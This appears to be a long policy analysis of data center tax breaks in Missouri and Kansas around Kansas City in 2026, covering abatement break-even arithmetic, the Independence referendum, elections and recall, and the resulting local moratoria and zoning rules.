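The $6.26 billion doesn't include sales tax either. The City of Independence says a Chapter 100 deal may also exempt a company's construction materials and equipment from sales tax. Missouri's state rate is 4.225%, so if Nebius bought all $144 billion of equipment tax-free, it would save another $6.1 billion, roughly doubling the total tax break.

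### Missouri's sales tax exemption

Missouri's exemption covers nearly everything a data center buys, including computers, machinery, construction materials, electricity, water and internet service. It applies to both state and local sales taxes. The Missouri Budget Project's *Data Centers Without Guardrails Can Cost State and Local Governments Billions* (2026), which argues for suspending the program, sets out the thresholds:

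| | New data center | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | $25 million | $5 million |
| Minimum new jobs | 10 | 5 |
| Longest exemption | 15 years | 10 years |

The jobs must pay at least 150% of the county's average wage. A hyperscale project can easily meet these requirements. Metrobloks, for example, plans to invest 56 times the required minimum.

The law does set one limit on the exemptions. Hancock writes in *The Weekender*, a newsletter from the news site Missouri Independent, that it caps each exemption at the state's projected net fiscal benefit. If the state projects a net benefit of $50 million, it shouldn't exempt more than that. But the cap is only as accurate as the projection, and a projection that assumes the company would otherwise stay away will count all of its taxes as a benefit.

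In 2015 the state expected the program to cost a little over $1 million in state revenue and about $970,000 in local revenue. Those estimates assumed a single company investing no more than $25 million. By March 2026 the state had approved 13 projects, according to Renaud (2026), *Data centers exempted from sales and use taxes*, in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch.

The cost has clearly passed the original estimate, but by an uncertain amount. Missouri's revenue department wrote in March that "$786,490,250 has been exempt" so far and that another $1.6 billion is eligible through 2039, in comments published in the Missouri State Auditor's Office's *Proposal Related to Chapter 144, RSMo* (2026). These figures could refer to tax or to purchases. If they refer to purchases, and the combined state and local rate was about 8%, the tax forgone so far is around $63 million. If they refer to tax, it is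 the full $786 million. Missouri keeps each company's exemption confidential, so outsiders can't check the total by adding up projects.

Schools lose some of this money too, because one cent of state sales tax on each dollar spent goes into a fund shared among Missouri's school districts. Sky Mart, a teacher in the Northland, objected to Project Mica partly for this reason. If Google bought $9 billion of equipment for the campus, the state's school districts would together lose $90 million over the life of the project.

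The revenue department was commenting on a proposed ballot initiative to repeal the exemption for new applicants only. Companies already approved would have kept their tax breaks until they expired. State budget staff assumed the repeal would take effect on January 1, 2027, if voters passed it in November 2026. Higginbotham still described the exemption as current on November 20, after the election.

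Kansas City's finance staff said the repeal might help the city's budget. Clay County, where Google is building, estimated it would gain about $500,000 a year. That estimate covers $50 million of construction and $4.5 million of utilities but no servers. At the county's rate of seven-eighths of a cent, $1 billion of servers would bring in $8.75 million, so the county's figure could be far too low if large data centers kept coming.

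A television ad for a different measure, Amendment 5, caused confusion over the summer by promising to close a tax loophole for big technology companies. Hancock explained that the amendment was mainly about replacing the income tax with a broader sales tax and would have left the data center exemption for the legislature to decide. He added that Governor Kehoe, the amendment's most prominent supporter, had backed the exemption as a state senator.

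### Kansas's sales tax exemption

Kansas set much higher thresholds when it passed its exemption in 2025. A project needs at least $250 million in investment and at least 20 new jobs to qualify, and its equipment and construction materials are then exempt from sales tax for 20 years. The exemption doesn't appear to cover electricity, since De Soto is counting on sales tax from the power its data centers use. This is a big difference from Missouri for a campus that runs around the clock for decades.

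At the Kansas state rate of 6.5%, the company saves $65 million on every $1 billion of exempt purchases. Holscher now regrets voting for the law.

Kansas gives data centers another tax break that gets much less attention. Since 2006, it has exempted new machinery and equipment from property tax for all businesses. A data center in De Soto therefore owes no property tax on its servers, with or without an abatement.

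That makes one of the state's examples misleading. The Kansas Department of Commerce cites Loudoun County, Virginia, which collected roughly $663 million in local tax revenue from data centers in 2022. The department says revenue can be large where policy captures the value of the equipment. But Loudoun taxes computers every year, which a Kansas city can't do.

### Other states' costs

Several states have badly underestimated the cost of their exemptions. Georgia's will cost $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2026, more than seven times the original projection, and Virginia's projected cost rose from $81 million to $1.7 billion, according to figures from Good Jobs First cited by the Missouri Budget Project. Texas expects to forgo $3.2 billion over two years. ITEP, a tax research group in Washington, reported that the Texas comptroller's office has audited only 20 of the 138 data centers in the program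 and found six of those 20 breaking the terms.

These costs rose because companies built many more data centers than anyone expected. Opponents see a program out of control, but a supporter could say the growth means the program worked. The totals alone don't show which view is right, because they count all the tax that companies didn't pay, including tax on projects that might never have come without the breaks.

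### The break-even chance

Suppose a data center would owe $100 in property tax without an abatement and $25 with one, and that the company will build if it gets the abatement. If the city refuses, it collects $100 if the company builds anyway and nothing if it doesn't. At a 25% chance that the company builds anyway, refusing brings in $25 on average, the same as granting the abatement. The abatement raises expected revenue if the chance is lower than that and reduces it if the chance is higher.

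For any deal, the break-even chance is what the company pays with the abatement divided by what it would owe without one.

| Deal | Paid with abatement | Owed without it | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Mica | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| Nebius, Independence | $651.5 million | $6.9 billion | 9% |
| Google, Montgomery County | $1.05 billion to $1.42 billion | $2.65 billion to $3.62 billion | About 40% |

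Montgomery County, a rural county in eastern Missouri, approved an abatement for another Google campus in June 2026. The figures come from KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026), which also reported that fire and ambulance districts will get their full normal tax. Google's buildings there would get no abatement under the proposal ABC 17 News described, so the true chance of breaking even is higher than 40%.

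A high break-even chance is good for the public because the abatement can pay off even if the company was fairly likely to come anyway. Nebius's break-even chance is much lower. To justify the deal, the council had to believe the chance of getting the campus at full tax was less than about one in ten.

One adjustment to these numbers is to subtract the cost of public services, which a data center needs however much tax it pays. If roads, fire protection and other services cost 10 in the first example, the abated project nets 15 and the fully taxed one nets 90, so the break-even chance falls from 25% to about 17%.

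But counting other revenue raises the break-even chance. Independence would collect its share of utility revenue from Nebius under either tax rate. If that came to $30 million every year, the break-even chance would rise from 9% to about 17%. It would also rise if the campus stayed after the abatement ended and paid full tax. Over 30 years, a campus on Google's terms would pay 1,125 out of a possible 3,000, for a break-even chance of 37.5%. However, money that far off is worth less today, and 25-year-old data centers may not have much taxable equipment.

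The example also assumes that the choice is between the whole project and nothing, but Nebius left open a smaller one. It told the council that without the abatements it was "unlikely the project would proceed at the same level of investment, if at all." A smaller campus could still be good for the schools, because at full tax, one with about a tenth of the planned investment would pay as much as the whole abated campus. The first phase alone would draw 225 of the roughly 1,025 megawatts in the first two phases, so if Nebius had built only that phase and paid full tax, the taxing bodies might have collected about twice as much as they would from the abated campus.

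### Whether the projects would have come anyway

Official evaluations of data center tax breaks differ widely on how much of the investment would have come without them. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's sales tax exemption would not have come without it. A 2022 evaluation for Georgia's state auditors estimated that about 70% of the investment there would have come anyway. If each project had a 10% chance of coming anyway, as Virginia's estimate implies, Mica's abatement easily pays for itself and Nebius's roughly breaks even before counting utility revenue. If the chance was 70%, both abatements lose a lot of money.

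Research on business incentives in general is closer to the Georgia result. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed about 30 studies in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives change between 2% and 25% of location decisions, which means at least three-quarters of the projects would have come anyway. But most of that research covers factories and offices with smaller incentives. A tax break worth billions of dollars for a data center, which could be in almost any state, should change more decisions.

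A state figure also cannot be applied directly to a city. A company that wants to be in the Kansas City area can refuse one suburb's terms and take another's, so each suburb might lose the project. The area as a whole has much less at stake. If Nebius had moved ten miles within Jackson County, the county would still have had the campus, but Independence's schools would have lost it.

The watchdog group Good Jobs First urged the Independence council to vote no, writing that there was "no demonstrated reason Independence must surrender nearly all of its property tax base." The Missouri Budget Project argues that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google need data centers so badly that they will keep building with or without subsidies. They probably will, but not necessarily in Missouri. In *Kansas City's Data Center Boom*, Tuohey (2025) also criticized the subsidies, from a free-market perspective,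 calling the city's incentives for Meta and Google "another costly gamble."

Critics have some better evidence in the companies' behavior, since companies don't usually start work on a site they expect to abandon. Nebius bought its land in Independence in December 2025, about three months before the council voted, and crews had started clearing it. In Montgomery County, Google's campus was already under construction when the county approved the abatement.

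But Nebius may have started work because it expected the tax break. Such abatements are routine in Missouri, and a company in a hurry might reasonably take the risk. Nebius could have resold the land, and the work it had done by March was tiny compared with the billions it planned to spend. When Mayor Rory Rowland asked what would happen without the abatement, the company's local attorney, Mark Coulter, said it would have to "take a hard look" at its long-term plans. Nebius had an incentive to say this whether or not it was true. Rowland still voted against the deal.

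Nebius's best argument is about equipment. The company said Missouri's tax code wasn't designed for such a concentration of high-value property, which is fair. Full tax would average about $345 million a year, almost all of it on servers that would owe no property tax across the state line in Kansas. It's quite plausible that the chance of Nebius building the full campus at full tax was below 10%.

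Rowland asked whether the project could go ahead with no abatement, and Coulter agreed that it wouldn't be financially feasible. That answer shows that Nebius needed some abatement, but it is little evidence of whether 75% would have been enough. Going from 75% to 90% cuts the payments from $25 to $10 for every $100 of tax otherwise due, so the extra break pays off only if there was less than a 40% chance that Nebius would have accepted 75%. Compared with a 60% abatement, which would leave payments of $40, the chance that Nebius would have accepted the smaller break would have to be below 25%.

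Google accepted 75% in Kansas City and roughly 60% on its equipment in Montgomery County. Google is much richer than Nebius and can finance a campus more cheaply, so Independence might not have been able to get the same terms. Good Jobs First suggested ways to ask for more without demanding full tax, such as shortening the abatement or granting tax breaks only after the company meets its targets. A shorter term would be the simplest to negotiate. By the city's projections, each year of full tax would bring in more than ten years of the agreed payments.

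## How far residents and voters forced the change

Jon Stephens cited public opinion when he explained Port KC's caution, and Higginbotham also describes local leaders slowing down as residents push back. The best evidence for this comes from Independence, where five council members voted for Nebius's tax breaks in March 2026. All three who have faced voters since have lost. But Independence voters have no say over Kansas City's mayor or Port KC, and only a small part of Independence turned out.

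### The blocked referendum in Independence

Nebius applied for its tax breaks in November 2025, which set off months of argument at council meetings. At the meeting on March 2, more than 45 people spoke against the deal, KCUR reported. The project had organized support from the school district, the Chamber of Commerce and many labor leaders. Mayor Rory Rowland and Brice Stewart, whose district includes the site, cast the two votes against the deal.

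Opponents started a referendum petition the next morning, hoping for an August vote to overturn the decision. The city rejected the petition on March 5. Four days later three residents, Rachel Gonzalez, Kharma Magers and Misty Vaughn, sued to force the city clerk to accept it.

The residents argued that, under the city charter, if they filed within 10 days of the council's vote, the ordinance could not take effect until the referendum process was complete. The city argued that under the charter, ordinances authorizing contracts or bonds take effect immediately and are exempt from referendums. Judge Jennifer Phillips agreed with the city on March 25, according to Palmer's *Court rules in favor of Independence*. Under that reading, residents could probably never use a referendum petition against a Chapter 100 tax break, because every such deal involves bonds and contracts. The council could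 still have called a public vote itself.

When the judge ruled, opponents had more than 2,000 of the roughly 3,700 signatures they needed, according to KCUR's *Judge says Independence residents can't force vote on data center tax breaks* (2026). They had about a week left to collect the rest, so they could plausibly have forced a public vote if the charter had allowed one.

### The April election

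After the ruling, opponents still had the city election on April 7, less than two weeks away. Two of the five council members who had approved the tax breaks were on the ballot, Bridget McCandless for mayor and Jared Fears for reelection to an at-large seat. The official counts are in two Jackson County Election Board reports, both titled *Election Summary Report* (2026), one for the February primary and one for the April election.

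| Candidate | Position on the project | February 3 | April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin King, mayor | Supported it, criticized the process | 2,054 | 7,784 |
| Bridget McCandless, mayor | Voted for the tax breaks | 3,403 | 5,081 |
| Cody Atkinson, council | Broadly supportive | 3,046 | 6,994 |
| Jackie Dorman, council | Opposed | 2,213 | 6,093 |
| Jared Fears, council | Voted for the tax breaks | 3,323 | 5,112 |
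| Lucy Young, council | Supported it | 3,095 | 4,237 |

In February McCandless led King by about 17 points, and Fears finished first in the council race. The tax vote came between the two elections, so it is the obvious explanation for the reversal.

McCandless was more vulnerable than her primary result suggests, though. About 57% of voters had chosen someone else, and residents were already fighting over Nebius. The two mayoral candidates eliminated in February, including Stewart, had 2,539 votes between them. Even if King picked up all of those votes in April and McCandless kept all of hers, he would still have beaten her by almost two to one among people who had not voted in the primary, about 3,200 votes to 1,700.

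Nearly 13,000 people voted for mayor in Independence, over a third more than in 2022 but still fewer than one in five registered voters. The last mayoral election to draw at least 10,000 voters was in 2014, according to Palmer's *Lingering anger in Independence over data center drives voter turnout*.

King, the new mayor, had publicly supported the data center before the election, so it's hard to agree with Gonzalez, who told Palmer that the result was "a referendum on this project in itself." King had also signed the referendum petition, visited the residents of Bly Road next to the site, and said the council should have negotiated a better deal. Many of the unions that backed Nebius endorsed him, according to Government Technology's *Data Center Opposition Impacts Elections in Missouri City*. Atkinson, the other winner who broadly supported the project, proposed spending some of the revenue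 on animal services.

Dorman was the only candidate fully opposed to the data center, according to KCUR's *After these Independence councilmembers supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026). Her 27% of the council vote understates her support, because each voter could choose two candidates. Her vote total equaled about 47% of the number of people who voted for mayor.

Independence voters clearly punished the council members who had approved the deal, but it is less clear what they thought of the data center itself. Vaughn, who helped lead the opposition, told KCUR that the controversy had become "a symbol of a much larger frustration" about transparency and whether the city was listening. A council could address much of that frustration by publishing plans earlier and meeting the neighbors, without refusing any projects.

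### The recall of John Perkins

Opponents next tried to recall John Perkins, the mayor pro tem, whose term ran into 2028. Their petition needed 1,104 signatures from his district but had only 745 by the deadline in late May. The charter allowed another 10 days, during which opponents raised the total to at least 1,214, according to Palmer (2026), in *Independence Councilman John Perkins to face recall vote after successful petition*.

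On July 6 the Independence council scheduled the recall vote for September 1 and unanimously adopted the city's 180-day pause (Palmer 2026, *Independence councilman faces September recall vote over data center support*). No other restriction in the area coincided as closely with a direct threat to an official's seat. But the pause does not apply to Nebius's campus, which the city's notice, *City Council approves temporary moratorium*, specifically exempts.

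Perkins lost the recall 1,120 votes to 526, according to the Jackson County Election Board's *Statement of Votes Cast* (2026). KCUR's *Independence’s AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (2026) reported that he was the first Independence council member ever recalled. Of 25 recall efforts over data centers nationwide, his was probably the first to reach a ballot, according to KSHB's *Independence councilman recalled by voters in his district* (2026).

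Fewer than 12% of the district's 14,250 registered voters took part in the recall election, and fewer people voted to remove Perkins than had signed the petition for it. Perkins complained that signatures from 8% of registered voters could force a recall with no real cause required. He has a point about the threshold, but his supporters had the same chance to vote, and only 526 people voted to keep him.

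The recall was about more than Nebius. Perkins didn't represent the area around the site, and his critics said he hadn't engaged enough with his own constituents before the vote. Organizer McKenna Cobb said people at the door kept bringing up roads and bridges, according to Palmer's *What comes next after Independence voters recall Councilman John Perkins*. Even Atkinson, who had won with the opposition group's support, spoke against the recall.

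By then the campaign had removed three of the council members who approved the tax breaks, but it hadn't reversed the tax breaks or stopped Nebius's construction.

### Pressure outside Independence

Independence is in Jackson County, so some county legislators answer to the same voters. The county adopted its pause 11 weeks after the April election, and its chairman cited a town hall in Independence. The residents' campaign seems very likely to have influenced that decision.

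The link to Kansas City's leaders is weaker. Lucas is in his second term and cannot run for a third in a row, and the mayor appoints Port KC's board, so neither he nor the board could lose office the way Perkins did. Council members could, or they could lose a race for higher office, and Kansas City elects a new mayor in 2027.

Some councils also approved projects despite opposition. Liberty granted Metrobloks its tax breaks on March 23, during the Independence fight but before any council member had lost a seat, so that decision is weak evidence of how officials respond to election defeats. Edgerton provides better evidence because its council approved DAMAC's data center in July, three months after the Independence election. However, its members may have worried more about a lawsuit from the developer than about losing votes.

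### The downtown tower

Opponents won their clearest victory in Kansas City, Missouri, against a project very different from the big campuses. Revitalization Unlimited, a Miami developer, proposed a 20-story, 384-foot data center at 934 Central Street in Quality Hill, a dense neighborhood beside downtown. It would have replaced the Western Newspaper Union Building, which has been on the National Register of Historic Places since 2003, according to a news report quoted in *Kansas City Rejects Downtown Data Center Amid Activist Outcry* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026).

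On December 31 the developer recorded an easement meant to protect the building permanently, but in March it proposed tearing the building down, which made its own case harder. Ethan Starr, who runs the preservation group Historic Kansas City, pointed out the contradiction to the City Plan Commission on August 5, Flores reported.

At that meeting, 55 people spoke over nearly two hours. The commission had also received 475 letters against the tower and none in favor. Chris Miller, a partner in the development firm, said many of the objections were "not founded in fact" and asked for time to get an independent impact study. The commissioners thought they already knew enough and voted 6-0 to deny the project. Commissioner Matt Hasek said the old building had almost twice as much "productive capacity" as the tower that would replace it.

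The developer could still ask the council to override the denial, and the proposal reached the council in November. *Council Dudes Restate Opposition Against Downtown KC Data Center* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) quotes a post in which Crispin Rea, a council member preparing to run for mayor, announced before the vote that he would vote no. He wanted to preserve the historic building and provide affordable housing, and said he and council member Eric Bunch had taken that position in July. The council unanimously rejected the proposal on November 12.

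A council member could easily have cast that vote without opposing data centers in general. The tower would have had about 141,000 square feet, roughly a fifteenth of the size of the Nebius campus, and stood among homes. Nebius already has a data center elsewhere in downtown Kansas City. The Star columnist David Hudnall questioned whether the developer meant to build the tower, according to *Proposed Downtown Kansas City Data Center Quickly Defeated?!?* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026).

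The tower drew 475 letters against it and none in favor, and the lack of support may be more informative about this project than the amount of opposition. Nebius had the backing of a school board, a chamber of commerce and unions because it offered them money or work. Apparently nobody in Kansas City expected to gain enough from the tower to write a letter supporting it.

Some opponents objected to more than the site. One letter writer called the tower "an absolutely dystopian idea" and another predicted that the data center bubble would soon pop, according to a New York Times article quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *NYT Celebrates Downtown Kansas City Data Tower Resistance* (2026). Even so, the case gives little indication of how the council would treat a campus on empty land in the Northland that came with a large payment to the local schools.

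### Organized turnout and general opinion

Meetings, letters and petitions attract people who feel strongly. Residents who mildly favor a data center, or don't care, are unlikely to spend an evening at city hall saying so. Officials who judge public opinion by who attends therefore tend to overestimate opposition, unless a union or school district brings out supporters.

Membership in online groups is even harder to interpret. The Facebook group Stop the AI Data Center in Independence had nearly 3,000 members at the start of March and more than 117,000 after the April election. That is almost the city's whole population, including children, so many members must live elsewhere. King, the group's candidate for mayor, got fewer than 8,000 votes.

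National polls, which include people who stay home, suggest that many Americans share the activists' opposition. In polling by the Annenberg center, opposition rose from 49% earlier in 2026 to 61% in the summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In a March Gallup poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, seven in ten Americans said they would oppose building an AI data center. The questions probably differed, so the rise in the Annenberg polling is more informative than the gap between the two polls. Neither figure is for Kansas City, where residents have more experience of these projects than most Americans and could be more hostile or more relaxed as a result.

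On November 3, voters in Ottawa, about an hour southwest of Kansas City, and in other Kansas cities approved bans on data centers, according to a KSHB report quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Hawley Help Against Downtown Kansas City Data Center* (2026). Many people who vote in a general election would never attend a planning meeting, so these votes are better evidence of ordinary opinion than letters are.

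Ottawa's commissioners had declined to act on the petition, which needed only 658 signatures. Residents sued, and a Franklin County judge put the question on the ballot, KSHB reported. Whether the ban takes effect also depends on the judge's final ruling. Somebody had already organized a petition in each of these cities, so they may be more hostile to data centers than the average Kansas city. De Soto, which expects a data center to bring in more than its annual budget, might vote differently.

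### The Kansas governor's race

On June 8, 2026, five months before the Axios article, Cindy Holscher, a Democratic candidate for governor, called for a moratorium on all new AI data centers in Kansas until the state had stronger protections. She emphasized energy costs in her campaign's *Sen. Cindy Holscher Calls for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The campaign said no other Democratic candidate for governor had taken that position.

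On May 14, Kansas state senator Doug Shane, a Republican, urged every local government in Johnson and Miami counties to support a data center moratorium. He said "my constituents are making it clear" that they want one (Gamboa, *Kansas legislator calls for data center moratorium in Johnson and Miami counties*).

In August Holscher won the Democratic nomination over Ethan Corson, whom the outgoing governor, Laura Kelly, had backed. Data centers had become a defining issue in the race, according to Democracy Now!'s *Focus Is on Affordability*. Holscher and her Republican opponent, state senate president Ty Masterson, had both voted for the 2025 sales tax break, but only Masterson still defended it, KSHB reported.

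Because of Holscher's position, the state legislative board of the SMART Transportation Division, a union that represents 6,000 Kansas workers, broke with decades of precedent and endorsed the Republican. The Kansas AFL-CIO also refused to endorse two Democratic legislators who supported moratoriums, although both had perfect scores on its report card, according to States Newsroom's *Kansas Democrats face political consequences for embracing public uprising against data centers* (2026).

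Masterson's support for data centers was conditional. At a forum in Olathe in August, he said a project should be refused if it didn't pay its own way on energy or if it used too much water, News From The States reported. He also argued that the United States must not lose an AI contest with China. Philip Sarnecki, who sought the Republican nomination, attacked the tax break and wanted county residents to vote on data centers, according to the Johnson County Post's *Kansas Governor candidates on the issues*. By the summer, candidates in both parties were promising voters some kind of limit.

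Holscher opposed new data centers and lost a traditional union ally, but still won statewide in Kansas in November. It is unclear whether the issue won her the election, because she also campaigned on affordability more generally and it was a good year for Democrats across the country.

### Other explanations for the shift

Rising electric bills were a political issue before any of these officials called for a pause. In the fall of 2025, Josh Hawley said that working people should not have to "subsidize some data center," KCUR reported. Lucas brought up utility bills that December, and Holscher put energy costs in the headline of her June announcement.

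But bills are one of the main reasons residents oppose data centers, so they contributed to the change mostly through public pressure. Bills alone also don't explain the timing, because Independence and Liberty both approved large tax breaks in March, when complaints about bills were already months old. Stephens didn't mention bills in the statement Axios published.

The national mood after the November elections fits the timing of the latest statements better. Axios published the remarks from Lucas and Stephens 17 days after the vote. *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026) reports that utility executives also shifted that month from promoting their data center pipelines to stressing affordability. An official who was undecided in October could reasonably have read the election results as a warning.

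Most of the local changes happened too early for the elections to explain them. Holscher announced her position in June, Jackson County and Independence adopted their pauses by early July, and the plan commission rejected the tower in August. The elections might explain why Lucas went from opposing one tower to asking for a citywide pause, but so might the Perkins recall, the tower fight or the activists' campaign for a ban. Port KC may also have stopped considering data centers well before a reporter asked, so the date of its statement doesn't show when it changed its position.

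The remaining explanation is that Lucas could now respond to angry residents by pausing new projects without giving up those already approved. By November 2026 Meta's campus was running, Google's second campus was under construction, and Port KC had approved Project Kestrel. Independence had taken the same approach in July, when it paused new applications and let Nebius continue.

Officials became cautious about future projects, but none of the three proposed canceling an existing one. Cities that still had a lot to gain, such as De Soto, were more willing to continue with projects. In November, the De Soto council postponed its vote on Digital Realty, but members said they needed time to read the agreement.

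Residents' opposition is the best explanation for why officials wanted to slow data center development, particularly in Jackson County and Independence, where restrictions followed within months of the April election. If nobody had objected, Port KC could have kept taking applications, and Evergy's long waiting list suggests there would have been some. In Kansas City, Missouri, public pressure probably mattered too, but officials had little to lose from a pause, which made it much easier to give in.

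The idea that officials backed restraint because they had little to lose fits Holscher least well. States Newsroom reported that four companies had applied for the Kansas sales tax exemption by August and that the state was still reviewing their projects. A statewide pause could therefore have put investment at risk. She also took her position before the primary, without knowing whether it would gain her more votes than it lost.

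## What the restrictions stop and what they leave alone

The restrictions that local governments around Kansas City adopted in 2026 mostly affect data centers that nobody has applied to build yet. They don't cancel projects already approved, and each applies only within one city or on the land one county regulates.

| Place | Rule and date | What it covers | What it leaves alone | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
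| Kansas City, Missouri | Zoning code, January 15 | New data centers of every size, with a dividing line at 500,000 square feet | Apparently, plans the city had already approved | None |
| Jackson County | 180-day pause, June 22 | All applications for data centers and large batteries | Land inside city limits | December 19, 2026 |
| Independence | 180-day pause, July 6 | New applications for data centers and large batteries | Projects already submitted or approved, including Nebius | January 2, 2027 |
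| Independence | Zoning rules, October 5 | Council approval for data centers above 5 megawatts | Nebius, and smaller data centers | None |
| Leavenworth County, Kansas | Three-month pause, 2026 | New data center developments | Probably land inside city limits | Three months after adoption |

### Kansas City's January code

Before 2026, Kansas City, Missouri, zoned a data center as a "communications service establishment," the same category as a radio or television studio, according to KCUR's *Kansas City just changed its zoning to make data centers harder to build*. The new ordinance added two data center categories to the code's industrial group, each with its own section of standards, as UMKC reported while the council was considering it.

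The "Data Centers" category covers projects smaller than 500,000 square feet. Their developers generally need a special use permit, which the city grants for one use on one site. Only these smaller data centers can go downtown, where they may take up no more than half of a building's ground floor near the street. A new downtown data center couldn't fill its whole ground floor, as one existing data center there does behind purple film.

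Bigger projects, such as Google's and Meta's campuses, count as "Large Format Uses," along with big warehouses and factories. Smart Cities Dive reported that they need the council's approval and will-serve letters from Evergy and KC Water.

Developers can't build either kind of data center in rural, residential, neighborhood or retail districts without a rezoning or a special use permit. They can still build data centers in manufacturing districts and master-planned developments, with new limits on noise and a required distance from the property line.

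City of Kansas City, Missouri's *KC Development Code Refresh* says large format uses "consume substantial amounts of land and energy with a low density of employment." But the city separates large data centers from smaller ones by floor area, which is a poor measure of energy use. Nebius plans roughly 1,025 megawatts in the first two phases of a campus of about two million square feet. At that power density, a 100-megawatt data center would need about 200,000 square feet, so Kansas City would put it in the smaller category. The developer would probably still need a special use permit, but KCUR describes that permit as an alternative to the council process, so the council might never vote on the project.

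The city would also learn very little from a will-serve letter about Evergy's capacity when a project generates its own power. The developer of the rejected downtown tower planned to do that on site with natural gas fuel cells, independently of Evergy, KCUR reported in July.

The code doesn't limit how much water or energy a data center may use, though some council members wanted to add such limits later. It also doesn't affect Port KC, which can grant tax breaks without public approval. Council member Nathan Willett said at the January meeting that the agency's data center incentives deserved more scrutiny.

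Even so, this was a big change for a city where most data centers had needed no discretionary approval. City Manager Mario Vasquez told the council that Kansas City seemed to be "at the cutting edge of regulation" and that many other city managers had asked for copies of the ordinance.

### The study the council ordered

The council ordered the city manager's impact study on January 29, two weeks after the zoning vote, according to the meeting record on tldrgov (2026), a site that posts council business. Smart Cities Dive dated both actions January 15. In the resolution ordering the study, Resolution 260075, the council also told Vasquez to review two chapters of the city code and the city's incentive policies. The resolution's title doesn't include a deadline.

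Ten months later, no findings appear to be public. The closest thing is a presentation from before the vote. On January 6, the city's chief environmental officer, Jensen Adams, told a council committee that data centers in Kansas City use six times as much energy as the city government does, Smart Cities Dive reported. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone's bill went up. Adams said the effect on the city's climate goals would depend partly on how quickly the grid becomes cleaner.

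### Jackson County's pause

Legislator Sean Smith's proposal would have stopped Jackson County from accepting, processing or approving rezonings, special and conditional use permits, site plans and building permits for data centers, according to *Missouri Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local pauses. The proposal had no exemption for any particular project. The legislature passed the final version 8-0, Ingram's (2026) reported.

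Jackson County's pause covers only unincorporated land, and Smith said in April that officials knew of no pending applications there, according to Knute's *Jackson County legislator introduces 120-day moratorium on new data center land use*. As far as anyone has reported, the pause didn't stop any projects.

Smith considered the lack of applications an advantage. The county could write its rules "when nobody's upset and it's not emotional," he told Knute, and developers would then know what to expect. He said he wasn't trying to prevent construction.

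He also worried that Nebius's campus would change the view from a county hiking and biking trail that now runs past farmland. The county owns the trail but has no say over the campus, which is inside Independence.

Smith wanted to change the rule on who hears about a project in advance. He told Knute that the county had to notify people within 250 feet of a proposed development, and he wanted to double that distance or set a minimum number of people to notify. The Beacon, a local news site, published notes from a county hearing that give the distance as 1,000 feet. A speaker at the hearing said even this would reach only four people around one site. A bigger radius may therefore not help much in farm country, and a minimum number looks like the better idea.

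According to the Beacon's notes, opponents of the pause said the worries about water and energy were overstated and that better technology would soon ease them. They also said a delay could deprive the county of jobs, tax revenue and a chance to improve low-value land. No applications were pending, so it's hard to see what the county would have lost in the first few months, though a developer looking for a site could have ruled it out.

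### Independence's pause and its 5-megawatt rule

On July 6, Independence stopped accepting, processing and issuing certain permits, licenses and applications for new data centers. According to the city, projects that developers had already submitted are exempt but must still meet its other requirements.

The council could take up a lease for the Patmos data center in November, during the pause, possibly because Patmos had applied in time or because a lease isn't one of the permits and licenses the pause covers.

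Independence and Jackson County also paused battery energy storage systems, which are banks of large batteries that store electricity. Some residents fear fires at these sites. But Adams told the Kansas City committee that batteries at data centers could help manage demand on the grid, so the pauses may also delay equipment that would reduce strain on it.

The Independence council approved permanent data center rules 91 days into the city's pause, on October 5 (Palmer, 2026, *Amid moratorium, Independence passes new rules for data center, battery storage zoning*). "Major" data centers, those with electrical loads greater than 5 megawatts, now need the council's approval, according to a KCTV5 report quoted by Tony's Kansas City.

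The draft that the council discussed in August went well beyond a council vote. Its main terms, as described by Ledonne, in *Independence looks to add more regulations, guidelines for future data center development*, were:

- Large data centers would have to be at least 500 feet from homes, schools, parks, hospitals and places of worship.
- Data centers should use closed-loop water systems.
- Any company receiving local, state or federal incentives would have to sign a community benefit agreement covering things like local hiring, school partnerships and public infrastructure.
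- Neighbors within a mile would get at least 15 days' notice of a required neighborhood meeting.

The planning commission wanted more information and wouldn't recommend the draft, so the council postponed it. It's unclear how many of the draft's terms are in the October rules. The 500-foot distance would be a serious limit in a suburb, since a single house would rule out about 18 acres around it.

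City Manager Troy Anderson told the August meeting that the harder problem was "not necessarily land use concerns. It's more utility-related." He wanted to know whether the city's utilities could support continued growth over the next decade. The council can't find that out through a zoning rule, but it can use one to refuse a project if the utilities can't support more growth.

### Leavenworth County and Tonganoxie

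Leavenworth County, on the Kansas side, passed a three-month pause, the shortest in the area. A week later, residents of Tonganoxie, a city of nearly 6,500 in the same county, asked their own council for an 18-month pause (Ledonne, 2026, *Tonganoxie residents submit petition for 18-month moratorium on data centers*).

They were trying to slow Project BlueStem, which the developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure wants to build on about 1,000 acres of a former ranch in the south of the city. A county pause normally wouldn't apply to land inside city limits, which would explain why they needed a separate pause. Hundreds of people signed. "I just don't feel like we should be the guinea pigs for data centers," resident Rebecca Davis told Ledonne.

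It's unclear whether Tonganoxie's council ever acted on the petition. The county did go on to approve permanent regulations in early December.

### Three projects under the rules

Three examples show what the new rules change: a new 100-megawatt campus on industrial land, a 4-megawatt facility in a commercial building, and the next phase of a campus the city has already approved.

| | New 100 MW campus | 4 MW facility | Next phase of an approved campus |
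|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City, before January 15 | By right in most of the city | By right in most of the city | Plan commission reviews the phase |
| Kansas City, now | Council vote and will-serve letters if it is 500,000 square feet or more; otherwise probably a special use permit | Special use permit in most places | Probably the same as before |
| Independence, before July 6 | Apparently allowed on suitable industrial land, with a council vote only on tax breaks | Apparently allowed on suitable land | Continues |
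| Independence, during the pause | City won't accept an application | City won't accept an application | Continues |
| Independence, after the pause | Council vote | No council vote under the 5 MW rule | Continues |

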